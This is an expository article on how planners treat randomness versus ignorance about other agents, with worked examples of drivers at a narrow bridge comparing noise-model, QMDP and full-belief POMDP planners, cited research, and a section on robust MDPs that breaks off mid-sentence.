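# Randomness or ignorance: how planners treat uncertainty about other agents

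## Randomness and ignorance about what another agent will do

An agent that plans several steps ahead has to predict the results of its actions, which may depend partly on what other people or machines do. Decision theorists, engineers and machine-learning researchers distinguish two ways to represent this uncertainty. The planner treats aleatory uncertainty as randomness that no observation available to it will reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something, and the right observation could reduce it. The two treatments can give the same odds for another agent's next move and still lead to different plans, because only a planner that treats its uncertainty as ignorance can expect to learn more.

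### Two drivers at a narrow bridge

A bridge is too narrow for two cars to pass, so one driver has to give way. Starting on Monday, a planner, which may be a person or the software of a self-driving car, meets two other drivers there every day. Anna gives way 60% of the time, and each of her decisions is independent of the others. Ben comes from a town where 60% of drivers always give way and 40% never do, and the planner does not yet know which kind he is. For the planner, the probability that each will give way on Monday is 60%.

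On Tuesday, Anna and Ben differ. Ben will do whatever he did on Monday, while Anna still has a 60% chance of giving way. Before the first meeting, the chance of two refusals in a row is therefore 16% for Anna and 40% for Ben. A planner that can tolerate one delay but not two faces a much greater risk with Ben, although the forecast for any single day is the same for both. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), two structural reliability engineers, argue in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that this is a more important reason to separate the two kinds of uncertainty than the obvious one, which is that the distinction shows what further study could reduce. Ignorance can make events dependent when a modeller might otherwise treat them as independent, and an analysis that misses this dependence can misjudge the risk to the whole system.

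Ben's habit is his type, which is a fixed hidden fact about an agent, such as its goal or its policy, that shapes all its actions. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. "Always give way" is a policy, and so is Anna's "give way with probability 0.6". The planner's belief is its set of probabilities over the possible types. The planner revises this belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each type by the probability that a driver of that type would have acted as the driver just did, then rescaling so that the total is 1. One observation of Ben is enough for the planner to learn his type.

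With most drivers, a planner faces both kinds of uncertainty at once. Suppose Carla comes from a town where 60% of drivers are courteous and give way 90% of the time, while 40% are pushy and give way 15% of the time. The probability that she gives way at a first meeting is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15, which is again 0.60. If she gives way, the probability that she is courteous rises to 0.54/0.60, or 90%, and the probability that she gives way next time rises to 82.5%. If she refuses, these probabilities fall to 0.06/0.40, or 15%, and about 26%. Even a planner that knew Carla's type would still sometimes predict her behavior wrongly.

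Two standard models fit these cases. A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step decisions in which the planner sees the current state and knows the probability of each possible next state. It suits Anna, because the state is the position of the cars and her 60% is included in those probabilities. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden and the planner has to infer it. It suits Ben and Carla, whose types are the hidden part. A planner can also model Ben with a plain MDP by averaging over his two types and treating each of his actions as an independent random draw. This produces a noise model of Ben that is identical to the correct model of Anna.

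### What counts as random depends on the model

Nothing so far explains why Anna gives way on some days and not on others. Suppose she gives way only when nobody is following her, which happens on 60% of days. A planner whose only camera faces the front of her car can predict her correctly no more than 60% of the time. If a second camera on the far bank shows the road behind her, the planner can work out the pattern within a few days and predict her correctly from then on. Anna behaves the same way throughout, but the second camera changes the planner's uncertainty about her from aleatory to epistemic, and learning the pattern then removes it.

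Fixed habits can also look random to a planner. Every driver from Ben's town has a fixed habit, but a planner that cannot recognise cars never knows whether it has met today's driver before. It therefore faces a new 60% draw each day, and what it observed on Monday doesn't help it predict what the driver will do on Tuesday.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe the same shift in a program that sorts examples into two classes. The classes overlap on a single measured feature, and no amount of data will tell them apart in the region of overlap. Adding a second feature separates them cleanly, but it also allows more candidate rules, so the program needs more data to choose among them. Randomness has been replaced with ignorance, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither category is absolute. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen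 likewise call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating classifiers, also makes the point about added measurements, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining".

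The choice between modelling something as random and modelling it as unknown can have unintended practical consequences. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter by a panel of American experts on earthquake hazard, compares two models of a site in the eastern United States. In one, earthquakes strike at random across a region, and in the other they come from faults whose number, position and state of stress nobody knows. Because so little is known about the faults, both models give about the same average hazard, but the model with faults contains far more epistemic uncertainty. Engineers who design for the average hazard therefore reach about the same answer with either model, while those who design for the median, as some do, reach different answers solely because of the choice of model.

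Some uncertainty fits neither label. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* treats separately the question of whether a model's variables and categories are adequate. Ben might belong to neither of the types on the planner's list, perhaps because he gives way only to drivers he knows. This is misspecification, which means that the other agent's true behaviour is not among the types considered. Bayes' rule doesn't correct for it, because the rule divides all the probability among the listed types however badly they all fit. Most inference assumes that the list is good. Hüllermeier and Waegeman doubt that anyone can measure this kind of uncertainty in practice, because that would mean assessing which list of hypotheses is right.

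### Disputes over the distinction

If a camera can turn randomness into ignorance, perhaps all everyday randomness is ignorance. A tossed coin follows the laws of mechanics, and someone who could measure the toss exactly could predict the result. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a partly machine-written post that the moderators of the forum LessWrong later delisted, makes this claim most bluntly, with quantum measurement as the only possible exception. The best reply, from a reader, was that tiny disturbances grow very fast. By the reader's estimate, a prediction of the molecules in a gas fails after 30 or 40 collisions if it leaves out the gravitational effect of moving one electron an immeasurably small distance at the edge of the visible universe. Anna's choice may well have causes in her nervous system, but a camera at the bridge won't show them, so the dispute hardly matters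 for a planner.

A more careful argument starts from *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning arguments, which holds that probabilities always describe somebody's rational degree of belief, even when chance causes the uncertainty. A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connects belief and chance. Suppose an observer thinks that the order of outcomes in an endless run of meetings with a driver carries no information. De Finetti proved that this observer's beliefs have the same form as beliefs about a driver who gives way independently each time, at a fixed but unknown rate. The cases of Anna and Ben then become two beliefs about that rate. Anna's case puts all the probability on 0.6, and Ben's puts 60% on 1 and 40% on 0.

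Even if all probability is belief, the distinction between randomness and ignorance still matters, because new evidence will change some beliefs and not others. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value. Both start with a 1/2 probability of heads. After one head, the probability of another is still 1/2 for the fair coin but 2/3 for the unknown one.

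Whether the distinction between randomness and ignorance matters depends on the decision. The National Academies panel observes that a rational person should accept the same bets on a coin just before the toss, when the uncertainty is all aleatory, as just after it, when the coin is covered and the uncertainty is all epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that must decide at once. It becomes relevant when the agent can wait or can act to find out more. The panel's exception is a building owner who must pay for expensive reinforcement if a later estimate of the hazard crosses a legal limit, but who gains little if the estimate falls. This owner should consider today how far the estimate may move. The panel states that the relevant quantity is the uncertainty that later evidence might explain, which can be much smaller than the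 uncertainty now labelled epistemic.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would base the whole subject on that idea and drop the aleatoric-epistemic distinction. They object that machine-learning researchers have used "aleatoric" for four distinct quantities and "epistemic" for three. They start instead from a decision and a loss, which measures how badly each action turns out. They define uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects from its best available action, and the reducible part as the amount by which it expects more data to lower that loss.

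The bridge makes a convenient test. Let the planner guess what each driver will do, and lose one point for a wrong guess. It guesses "gives way" for all three and expects to lose 0.40 points on each. Then let it watch them before guessing:

| Driver | Expected loss now | After one meeting | After very many meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

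Of the 0.40 points at stake with Carla, 0.28 are reducible, and a single meeting recovers 0.19 of those. These figures assume that the planner sees her choose. If it always stops well short of the bridge and waves her through, it learns nothing because she has nothing to decide. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore define uncertainty as reducible only relative to a decision, a method of learning and a policy for collecting observations. This is more precise, though for a planner it seems more like a repair of the old distinction than a replacement. Engineers still find the old terms useful. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) recommend modelling both kinds explicitly and finding the parameters that most affect the chance of failure, so that engineers know where to collect data. They also warn that the two kinds are mixed,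 because the model of the randomness is itself incomplete knowledge. The wind on a building is random, for example, but engineers estimate its odds from past records.

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as "reducible", meaning that more data will remove it. More recently, Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows with a small construction that this definition contradicts the standard way of measuring epistemic uncertainty. A hidden fair coin has landed heads or tails. All the training data come from a place where outcomes are random whatever the coin shows, but the prediction concerns another place, where the outcome always matches the coin. A million more examples from the first place would not reduce the uncertainty, while one example from the second would remove it. The uncertainty cannot be aleatory, because anyone who knew how the coin had landed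 would have none. Young therefore separates ignorance that more of the same data removes from ignorance that only data from another source removes. Planners often have the second kind of ignorance about drivers. A planner may watch Ben for a year on a wide road, where nobody needs to give way, and learn nothing about what he does at the bridge.

In between, the number of observations the planner needs depends on how rare the informative cases are. If one observation in a thousand comes from the bridge, Young's bounds imply that the planner needs thousands of observations, whereas a handful taken at the bridge would be enough.

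Young argues that reading "reducible" as "reducible in principle, by some data or other" concedes the point, because one then has to say which data. Young adds that working systems do follow the more literal reading, because programs that choose their own training examples respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same stream. Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among separately trained neural networks, but this method also fails here. In a noisy version of Young's construction, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (units of information) throughout training, while the estimate from the disagreement of eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035. A planner that relied on this estimate would wrongly conclude that it had nothing left to learn.

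A planner can often safely treat ignorance as randomness, because finding out more would take more time or effort than it saves. If knowing Carla's type would save two seconds and discovering it takes five, the planner may as well treat her like Anna. On this view, the planner should weigh the value of information, meaning how much better it expects to do if it can observe something before it decides, against the time or effort needed to observe it. This seems right, and it makes the argument over what is truly random mostly unnecessary. But to find that information about Carla is worth only two seconds, somebody has to represent her type as unknown at least once, if only in a rough calculation, because in a noise model the value of that information is zero by assumption.

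### How people choose when luck looks knowable

People seem to recognise the difference, but it is less clear that they act on it. In *Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in decisions from experience*, Holwerda and Newell (2021) had 240 psychology students in Sydney choose 110 times between a safe option, which paid very close to 50 points, and a risky one with the same average and a wide spread. Half the students saw the same two pictures every time. The other half saw a slightly different picture of each option on every trial, which suggested that the details might help them predict the payoff. The details had no predictive value, and the payoffs came from the same distributions in both groups.

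The varying pictures shifted students' ratings of the risky option away from "random" and towards "knowable" by 0.74 points on a seven-point questionnaire (95% interval 0.14 to 1.33). The students also took the risky option about 6% more often, but that difference could easily be zero. In a second experiment, 137 students chose on each of 100 trials whether to see the payoff or collect it unseen, so looking meant giving up that trial's payoff. The ratings shifted by the same amount, and the two groups chose to look about equally often. Most students looked only around five times, so the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small effect.

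In other studies, behaviour does respond to the kind of uncertainty. Green, Benson and colleagues (2010), in *Alterations in choice behavior by manipulations of world model*, strongly changed people's choices by varying cues about how outcomes were produced, although the outcomes were statistically identical. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, describe an experiment by Schul and colleagues in which participants were told that a target had been placed either by chance or by a person with a reason to deceive them. Those told it was chance were more likely to settle on the option that won most often, which suggests that people try to figure out an opponent. People also look for patterns in random events. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* reports on 84 adults in a purely random guessing task. Its model-based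 analysis estimated that 85% searched for patterns and that the search lowered their performance by only 6%. These studies don't show that people clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. When Lob (2024) increased either kind for 185 participants, they reported more of both.

### Three ways to plan

A planner facing Ben or Carla can handle its ignorance in three ways, which differ in how much they make of future observations.

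A planner that adopts the noise model can never learn from what another agent does. It gives Ben a 60% chance of giving way on Monday and 60% again on Tuesday, whatever happened on Monday. For Anna, with only the front camera, this is the right approach, and it takes little compute. For Ben, it means waiting every day to see whether he will give way, even though he never has.

Passive learning means revising the belief after each step while planning as if it will never change again. A passive learner will know on Tuesday what kind of agent Ben is, but on Monday it plans as though its belief will stay at 60%. It therefore places no value on what an action might reveal, and it learns only incidentally, from actions it would have taken anyway. If it plans to wait short of the bridge, where Carla has no decision to make, it can keep waiting there with its belief unchanged.

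Planning to learn means choosing actions by considering what the planner will believe afterwards. Before meeting Carla at the bridge, the planner can calculate that it will end up either 90% sure that she is courteous, with probability 0.6, or only 15% sure, with probability 0.4. These average to 60%, its current belief, so it cannot predict which way its belief will change. But it can prepare a different plan for each case and count the benefit of having both ready. An action such as edging forward a metre to see whether she slows may then be worth the time it takes. In a POMDP, the planner does this by treating its belief as part of the state, which its actions change just as they change the car's position. The calculation grows quickly, since twenty meetings with two possible outcomes each make more than a million possible histories. Most practical planners therefore take shortcuts.

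## A driver who may or may not give way: one decision under four planners

Consider an invented example with round numbers, small enough to check by hand. A planner wants to cross a junction while another driver approaches. He comes from Ben's town, so there is a probability of 0.6 that he always gives way and 0.4 that he never does. The planner can do one of four things:

| Action | Payoff | What follows |
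|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 if he gives way, −20 if he does not | The encounter ends |
| Take a detour | 2 | The encounter ends |
| Edge forward | −1 | The planner sees his reaction and chooses again |
| Hang back | −0.5 | The planner sees nothing and chooses again |

For now, we assume that his reaction to the edging reveals his type for certain. The number of turns is unlimited, and a point later is worth as much as a point now.

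Going is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so a planner that had to commit immediately would take the detour. The other two actions postpone the decision. Their value depends on what information the planner assumes it will have when it chooses again, and planners differ most in this assumption.

### Four formulas

Let b be the belief, so b(t) is the probability of type t. Let r(t, a) be the immediate payoff of action a against type t, and r(b, a) the average of those payoffs weighted by the belief. V is the value of the best plan from the next turn on. It is zero after going or taking the detour, because both end the encounter. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, give general versions of three of the four formulas below, for a planner among agents whose policies it does not know, and compare such planners in a route-finding task. Their versions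 also include the visible state, such as each car's position, and discount later payoffs, but neither matters at this junction.

A planner with the noise model uses

value of a = r(b, a) + V(b)

The action leaves the belief b unchanged. The detour is the best way to end the encounter, so V(b) is 2. Edging forward is then worth −1 + 2 = 1 and hanging back is worth −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so the planner takes the detour and gets 2.

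Some planners simply pick the most probable type, m, and plan as if it were certain:

value of a = r(m, a) + V(m)

Here m is "always gives way", so going is worth 10, hanging back 9.5, edging forward 9 and the detour 2. The planner therefore goes, although the true expectation is −2, because the formula leaves out the 40% chance of a refusal and the 20-point loss it would bring. The size of the possible loss doesn't affect its choice. It would go even if the probability that he gives way were 51%, when the true expectation is −4.7.

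QMDP, a shortcut that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced, works out the best plan against each type separately and then averages:

value of a = sum over types t of b(t) × [r(t, a) + V(t)]

V(t) is the value the planner can get when the driver's type is certain, which is 10 if he gives way and 2 if he does not. Hanging back is therefore worth 0.6 × 9.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 6.3 and edging forward is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8, so QMDP hangs back. This gives no new information about the driver, so on the next turn the belief that he will give way is still 60% and the calculation gives the same result. QMDP hangs back forever, and after four turns it has lost 2 points, which equals the value of the detour.

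The full belief planner uses

value of a = r(b, a) + sum over observations o of P(o | b, a) × V(b′)

P(o | b, a) is the probability of seeing o after action a, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after o. Hauskrecht (2011) derives this equation for general POMDPs in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. After edging forward, the planner observes the driver giving way with probability 0.6 and goes, or observes the driver refusing with probability 0.4 and takes the detour. Edging forward is therefore worth −1 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.8. Hanging back only delays this by a turn and is worth 5.3, so the planner edges forward.

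| | Noise model | Likeliest type | QMDP | Full belief planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | −2 | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Edge forward | 1 | 9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Hang back | 1.5 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Choice | Detour | Go | Hang back for ever | Edge forward |
| True expectation | 2 | −2 | Loses 0.5 a turn | 5.8 |

All four planners start from the same 60% belief, but only the last achieves a higher value than the detour. Zhu and Lin describe hybrid planners that revise the belief for a few simulated steps and then hold it fixed for the rest of the calculation. At this junction, one step of revision is enough. The planner simulates the driver's reaction and updates its belief to 1 or 0, and from there even the noise model gives the right values of 10 and 2.

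### Why the noise model never pays to look

In the noise model, V(b) is the same whatever the planner has just done or seen. Edging forward is therefore worth 1 less than the detour, and it would remain worse however revealing the observation or small the penalty. The planner's 60% belief about the other driver is correct, but it is cautious because its model gives no extra value to looking first and going only if he gives way. That leaves two real options, gambling on the 60% or settling for 2. Zhu and Lin attribute the poor plans to leaving out the effect of future observations on the belief.

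A passive learner does no better, because it takes the detour on the first turn and drives away without seeing anything.

The detour would be the right choice with Anna, who decides afresh every time. Whether she slows when the planner edges forward does not predict what she will do a turn later, so even a full belief planner would not edge forward just to test her.

The noise model does not always make a planner cautious. If p is the probability that the driver gives way, going is worth 30p − 20, which exceeds the detour's 2 once p is above 0.733. At p = 0.9, a planner with the noise model drives straight across and expects 7 points. Edging forward first is worth 1 + 8p, or 8.2, because it avoids the 20-point loss in the one case in ten when the driver does not give way. Edging forward is the best first move for every p between 0.125 and about 0.95, but in that range a planner with the noise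 model takes the detour when p is below 0.733 and drives straight across when p is above it.

### The value of information

Without looking first, the planner's best expected reward at the junction is 2. If it could look without penalty, it would go when the driver gives way and take the detour when he does not, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. The value of information is the difference, 4.8, so looking is worthwhile if the penalty is smaller than that. Edging forward to look carries a penalty of 1, which leaves a net gain of 3.8.

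Other baselines give different figures. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, trace the idea to work by Howard in 1966. They subtract the value of a plan that ignores all observations from the value of one that responds to every observation. At the junction this gives 5.8 − 2 = 3.8, because the 5.8 already includes the penalty for looking. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) compares an informative action with the alternative actions. The best alternative to edging forward now is to hang back and edge forward next turn, so this measure gives only 0.5, the value lost by waiting one turn. For a planner deciding whether to look, the useful figure is 4.8, which it can compare directly with the penalty for looking.

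Free information can't make a planner with a correct model worse off on average. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, prove this by noting that the planner could always ignore what it saw. Laouar and colleagues reach the same result from the shape of the value function. At the junction, the planner's expected value without a look is the larger of 2 and 30p − 20. Plotted against p, this is a flat line that bends upwards at p = 0.733. With a perfect look, the plot is a straight line from 2 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1. A curve that only bends upwards cannot rise above the straight line between its ends, and the gap between them is the value of the look.

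The gap is widest at the bend, where it is about 5.9. It is only 4 at p = 0.5, where the driver's type is most uncertain, because the gap depends on how close the planner is to switching its decision. For the same reason, Laouar and colleagues object to planners that seek out whatever most reduces the entropy of their belief, a standard measure of how spread out it is. An observation can shift a belief a long way but have no value if it doesn't change the decision. Suppose that the planner assigns a 90% probability to the driver giving way, and an observation will move that to either 85% or 95%. If its only choices are to go or take the detour, it will go in both cases, so the observation has no value. To save computation, their own algorithm plans separately for each possible observation only where doing so improves the value by more than a set fraction, and they prove a limit on how much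 value this can lose.

The full belief planner's formula has no bonus for learning and no separate rule about when to explore. The planner edges forward because the better decisions that follow gain more points than edging forward loses. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, present this uniform treatment of acting and finding out as a feature of POMDPs, and Hauskrecht gives it as one of the main differences from ordinary MDPs. Hauskrecht's example is a doctor who can wait, order tests or operate. A test helps the patient only by improving the doctor's choice of treatment, and waiting may let the disease get worse.

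### Why QMDP never pays to learn

Unlike the noise model, QMDP takes account of the driver's type and, like the full belief planner, allows for learning it. But QMDP assumes it will learn the type whatever it does. In its formula, V(t) is the same after edging forward as after hanging back, so the two actions differ only in their immediate penalty, and QMDP picks the one with the smaller penalty. That choice would be right if a roadside sign were about to display the driver's type, because hanging back would then be worth 6.3.

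The survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that QMDP's values are never lower than the true ones, and never higher than those of a simpler shortcut that assumes the hidden state is already known. At the junction, the simpler shortcut gives 6.8, QMDP 6.3 and the exact calculation 5.8. Even a small overestimate can lead to a bad decision, and here half a point is enough to keep the planner waiting for ever.

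Arora and colleagues go further and argue that planners of this kind assign no value to gathering information. They use the tiger problem, a standard test in which an agent chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. In their version, opening the safe door earns a reward of 100 and opening the other earns nothing, while listening carries a penalty of 1 and reveals where the tiger is. They write that QMDP will never listen, so it has an even chance of opening the wrong door.

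This doesn't follow from the formula they print. QMDP values either door at 50 and listening at −1 + 100 = 99, so it listens. But it does so for a bad reason. It assumes that it will know where the tiger is after one turn, and listening is the only way to let a turn pass without opening a door. Similarly, if hanging back weren't an option at the junction, QMDP would edge forward, see the reaction and get its 5.8.

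Their other example supports them better. A drone has to find a car somewhere in a grid of nine cells. It loses 2 points if it climbs to inspect the whole grid and 1 if it flies to a neighbouring cell. To avoid the larger loss, QMDP sets off in some direction without looking. So the accurate claim seems to be that QMDP never gives up points to learn, though it may learn by accident when the informative action also loses the fewest points or earns the most.

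People still use QMDP because the full calculation is so hard. In this example, with one driver, two types and a perfect look, it takes a line of arithmetic. But Hauskrecht explains that finding the best plan for a POMDP over a fixed number of steps is, in general, PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems in that class. With an unlimited number of steps and discounted payoffs, the corresponding decision problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

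Practical planners therefore often estimate values by simulating possible futures, which can reintroduce the earlier mistake. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* describes this problem in POMCP, a widely used planner of this kind. Gathering information delays the reward and helps only if the right actions follow, so simulations tend to concentrate on other actions.

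The effect can be large at this junction. If the planner's early simulations choose at random between going and the detour after edging forward, the average is (10 + 2)/2 = 6 against a driver who gives way and (−20 + 2)/2 = −9 against one who refuses. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, these sum to zero, so after the cost of edging forward the action appears to be worth −1. Its true value is 5.8. POMCP finds the right values with unlimited time, but a planner that stops simulating too soon will take the detour, as it would with the noise model, even though its model of the driver is correct.

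### When one forecast is enough

Most of the disagreement disappears if the planners cannot edge forward or hang back. The noise model, QMDP and the full belief planner all value going at −2 and the detour at 2, so they choose the detour. Only the planner that acts on the most likely type still goes. The expected payoff of a single decision is the same whether the 60% describes a driver who acts at random or one whose type is unknown.

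*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. If a decision's payoff depends only on a particular set of outcomes, a planner with accurate odds for the whole set loses nothing by relying on them, and small errors in the odds can cause only a limited loss. For one crossing, the set contains one outcome, so the planner needs only the 60%.

The condition is that only one outcome matters, and even a single decision can depend on more than one. Wen and colleagues describe a website that recommends two films to a customer and succeeds if the customer enjoys at least one. The customer is equally likely to be one of two types. The first type is practically certain to enjoy film A and dislike film B, and the second is practically certain to enjoy B and dislike A. Two milder films, C and D, each have a 62% chance of pleasing a customer of unknown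 type, compared with 50% for A and 50% for B. If the site chooses by these separate odds, it recommends C and D, and about 13% of customers enjoy neither. If it recommends A and B, practically everyone enjoys one of them. The site makes only one decision and learns nothing from it, but choosing by the separate odds still gives the worse recommendation, because the customer's type links the two outcomes.

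When the planner can act again, the odds for the next step can also hide which action is worth trying. Wen and colleagues give the example of a row of slot machines. All but one pay out at random half the time. The last either always pays or never does, with equal probability. Each machine has a 50% chance of paying on the next play, so a planner that uses only those odds cannot tell them apart. The best plan is to try the last machine first, stay with it if it pays, and switch to any other if it doesn't. After the first play, this plan wins an average of 75% of plays instead of 50%.

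### When his reaction is hard to read

A real driver may slow down because of a pothole, or fail to slow because he noticed the planner late, so suppose the planner reads his type correctly only with probability q. It edges forward once, then goes if he seems to give way and takes the detour otherwise. With probability 0.6q, it goes and the driver gives way, which scores 10 points. With probability 0.4(1 − q), it goes and the driver refuses, which scores −20. In the remaining cases, which have probability 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q, it takes the detour and scores 2. After subtracting 1 point for edging forward, the expected score is 13.6q − 7.8.

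With a perfect reading, this value is 5.8, as before. When q is below about 0.72, it is less than 2, the value of the detour, so the planner does better to take the detour at once than to look once first. Below about 0.65, looking would not help even if it carried no penalty. The planner's belief that the driver will give way would be under 0.733 even after an apparent sign of giving way, so it would take the detour whatever it saw.

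The planner can also look more than once. If each reading is independent of the others, the best plan at q = 0.8 is to keep edging forward until the signs of giving way outnumber the signs of refusal by two, and then go. If the signs of refusal ever outnumber the signs of giving way, the planner takes the detour. This raises the value from 3.08 for a single look to about 3.38. The accuracy at which looking becomes worthwhile falls only slightly, from about 0.72 to 0.70, because every further look subtracts another point. If the readings are not independent, for example because a pothole makes every driver slow at the same spot, a second look repeats the first mistake and loses another point.

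When a driver's reactions are this hard to interpret, the planner therefore loses little or nothing by using the noise model. At q = 0.7, the best possible plan is worth about 2.03, and the detour is worth 2.

### When the noise model is too hopeful

So far the noise model has mostly made the planner miss an opportunity, but it can also make a bad plan look safe. Suppose the planner will meet this driver three times and needs him to give way at least once. In the noise model, the chance of three refusals is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, so the planner estimates a 94% chance of success. But this driver's type is fixed, so the true chance is 60%.

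The gap widens with every repetition. In a similar example from Wen and colleagues, a random coin and a coin that always lands the same way both have a 1/3 chance of tails on the next toss. The chance of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 with the random coin and still 1/3 with the other.

A planner that gets its probabilities from a trained neural network may be unable to distinguish randomness from ignorance. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a network that splits its prediction between two labels for a picture. The picture may be truly ambiguous, or the network may have had too little training, and a single prediction looks the same either way. A joint prediction for two labels of the same picture can distinguish these cases, because if the problem is only too little training, the network should assign a high probability to the two labels matching.

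Tests that score one prediction at a time cannot detect this difference. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for such systems, also scores predictions of ten outcomes together, which reveals clear differences between methods. An equivalent test for the junction is to check the probability the network gives to the driver refusing three times in a row. It will be near 6% if the network treats him as random and near 40% if it treats him as unknown.

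This overestimate can change the plan. Suppose the planner can brake in time, so that a refusal loses 5 points instead of 20, and that it may try to cross up to three times. It can no longer edge forward or hang back, but it can still take the detour after a first or second failed attempt. In the noise model, the last attempt is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. With two attempts left the value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5 + 4) = 5.6, and with all three it is 6.24. The planner tries to cross and keeps trying after each refusal, because the remaining attempts still seem better than the detour. But a driver with a fixed type who refuses once will refuse all three times, so the planner's true expectation is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0, which is worse than the detour. At the original junction, the same model made the planner too cautious to edge forward.

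A full belief planner tries once and takes the detour if the driver refuses, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5 + 2) = 4.8. Here a passive learner does just as well. Its frozen belief makes it overvalue the first attempt, but it still makes the attempt, and if the driver refuses, it revises its belief to zero and takes the detour. The attempt that might earn 10 points also reveals the driver's type, whereas at the original junction the passive learner had to give up points to look, so it never looked. Arora and colleagues observe that shortcuts such as QMDP work well in problems of this kind, where the planner can learn what it needs from actions that are rewarding anyway.

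## An unknown model that is fixed once or redrawn at every step

At the junction, the planner knew what each type of driver would do and was unsure only which type it had met. Planners often know less. A planner queuing for the narrow bridge may have no idea how likely the queue is to clear in the next minute. Planning with an MDP requires that probability, so the planner has to form a belief about it. It also has to decide whether to assume that the probability stays the same from one minute to the next.

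*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément et al., 2026) defines the two main assumptions. In a static model, which treats the unknown odds as ignorance, the odds of each next state are drawn once, before the first step, and never change. In a resampled model, which treats them as randomness, new odds are drawn at every step, independently and from the same distribution. A planner that maximizes only its average payoff can replace a resampled model with a plain MDP that uses the average odds, so resampling is the noise model again, applied to odds instead of drivers. Planners that guard against the worst case often use a dynamic model, in which an imaginary adversary may choose new odds at every step.

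### A queue that may not clear

The smallest example in the paper has two states and no choices. An agent earns 1 point for every step that begins in the first state. At each step it stays there with probability X; otherwise it moves to the second state, where it remains forever and earns nothing. X is unknown, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point one step from now is worth 0.9 points today.

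The probability of staying at the first step is 1/2 under either assumption. If X is redrawn at every step, the probability of staying n times in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for ten steps. If X is fixed, the probability is the average of Xⁿ, or 1/(n + 1), which is about 9% for ten steps. A run of stays is more likely when X is fixed because each stay is evidence that X is high. After n stays, the probability of staying again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on.

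At a discount of 0.9, an agent expects 1/(1 − 0.9X) points if X is fixed at a known value. The average over all values of X is ln(10)/0.9, or about 2.56. If X is redrawn at every step, only its mean matters, and the agent expects 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82. The gap widens as the discount approaches 1. At 0.99, the agent expects 4.65 points if X is fixed and 1.98 if it is redrawn. With no discounting, the expected stay is infinite if X is fixed and two steps if it is redrawn.

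So a planner undervalues a good state that may last, and overvalues a bad one, if it wrongly assumes that the model is redrawn at every step. Suppose each step in the first state loses a point, as waiting in a queue might, and the driver can leave the queue at any time for a one-off loss of 2.2 points.

| Plan | Expected loss if X is redrawn | Expected loss if X is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 2.20 | 2.20 |
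| Wait one step, then leave if still stuck | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Wait until the queue clears | 1.82 | 2.56 |

A planner that assumes X is redrawn at every step will keep waiting no matter how long it has been stuck, because each step looks as promising as the first. If X is in fact fixed, this is the worst of the three plans. The best is to wait one step and then leave, since a queue that has failed to clear once will probably fail again. A passive learner also finds this plan, because waiting is attractive from the start. Either way, the planner has to remember how long it has waited, and an MDP whose only states are "in the queue" and "out of the queue" cannot record this.

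### Planning for the worst

The queue example assumed a probability for each value of X. Where a planner has no basis for such probabilities, it may know only that the odds lie within some set, perhaps a range of estimates from past data. A robust MDP is an MDP with a set of possible odds in place of a single known value, and planners usually solve it by worst-case planning, which means choosing the plan whose worst outcome over the whole set is best. At each state, the planner uses

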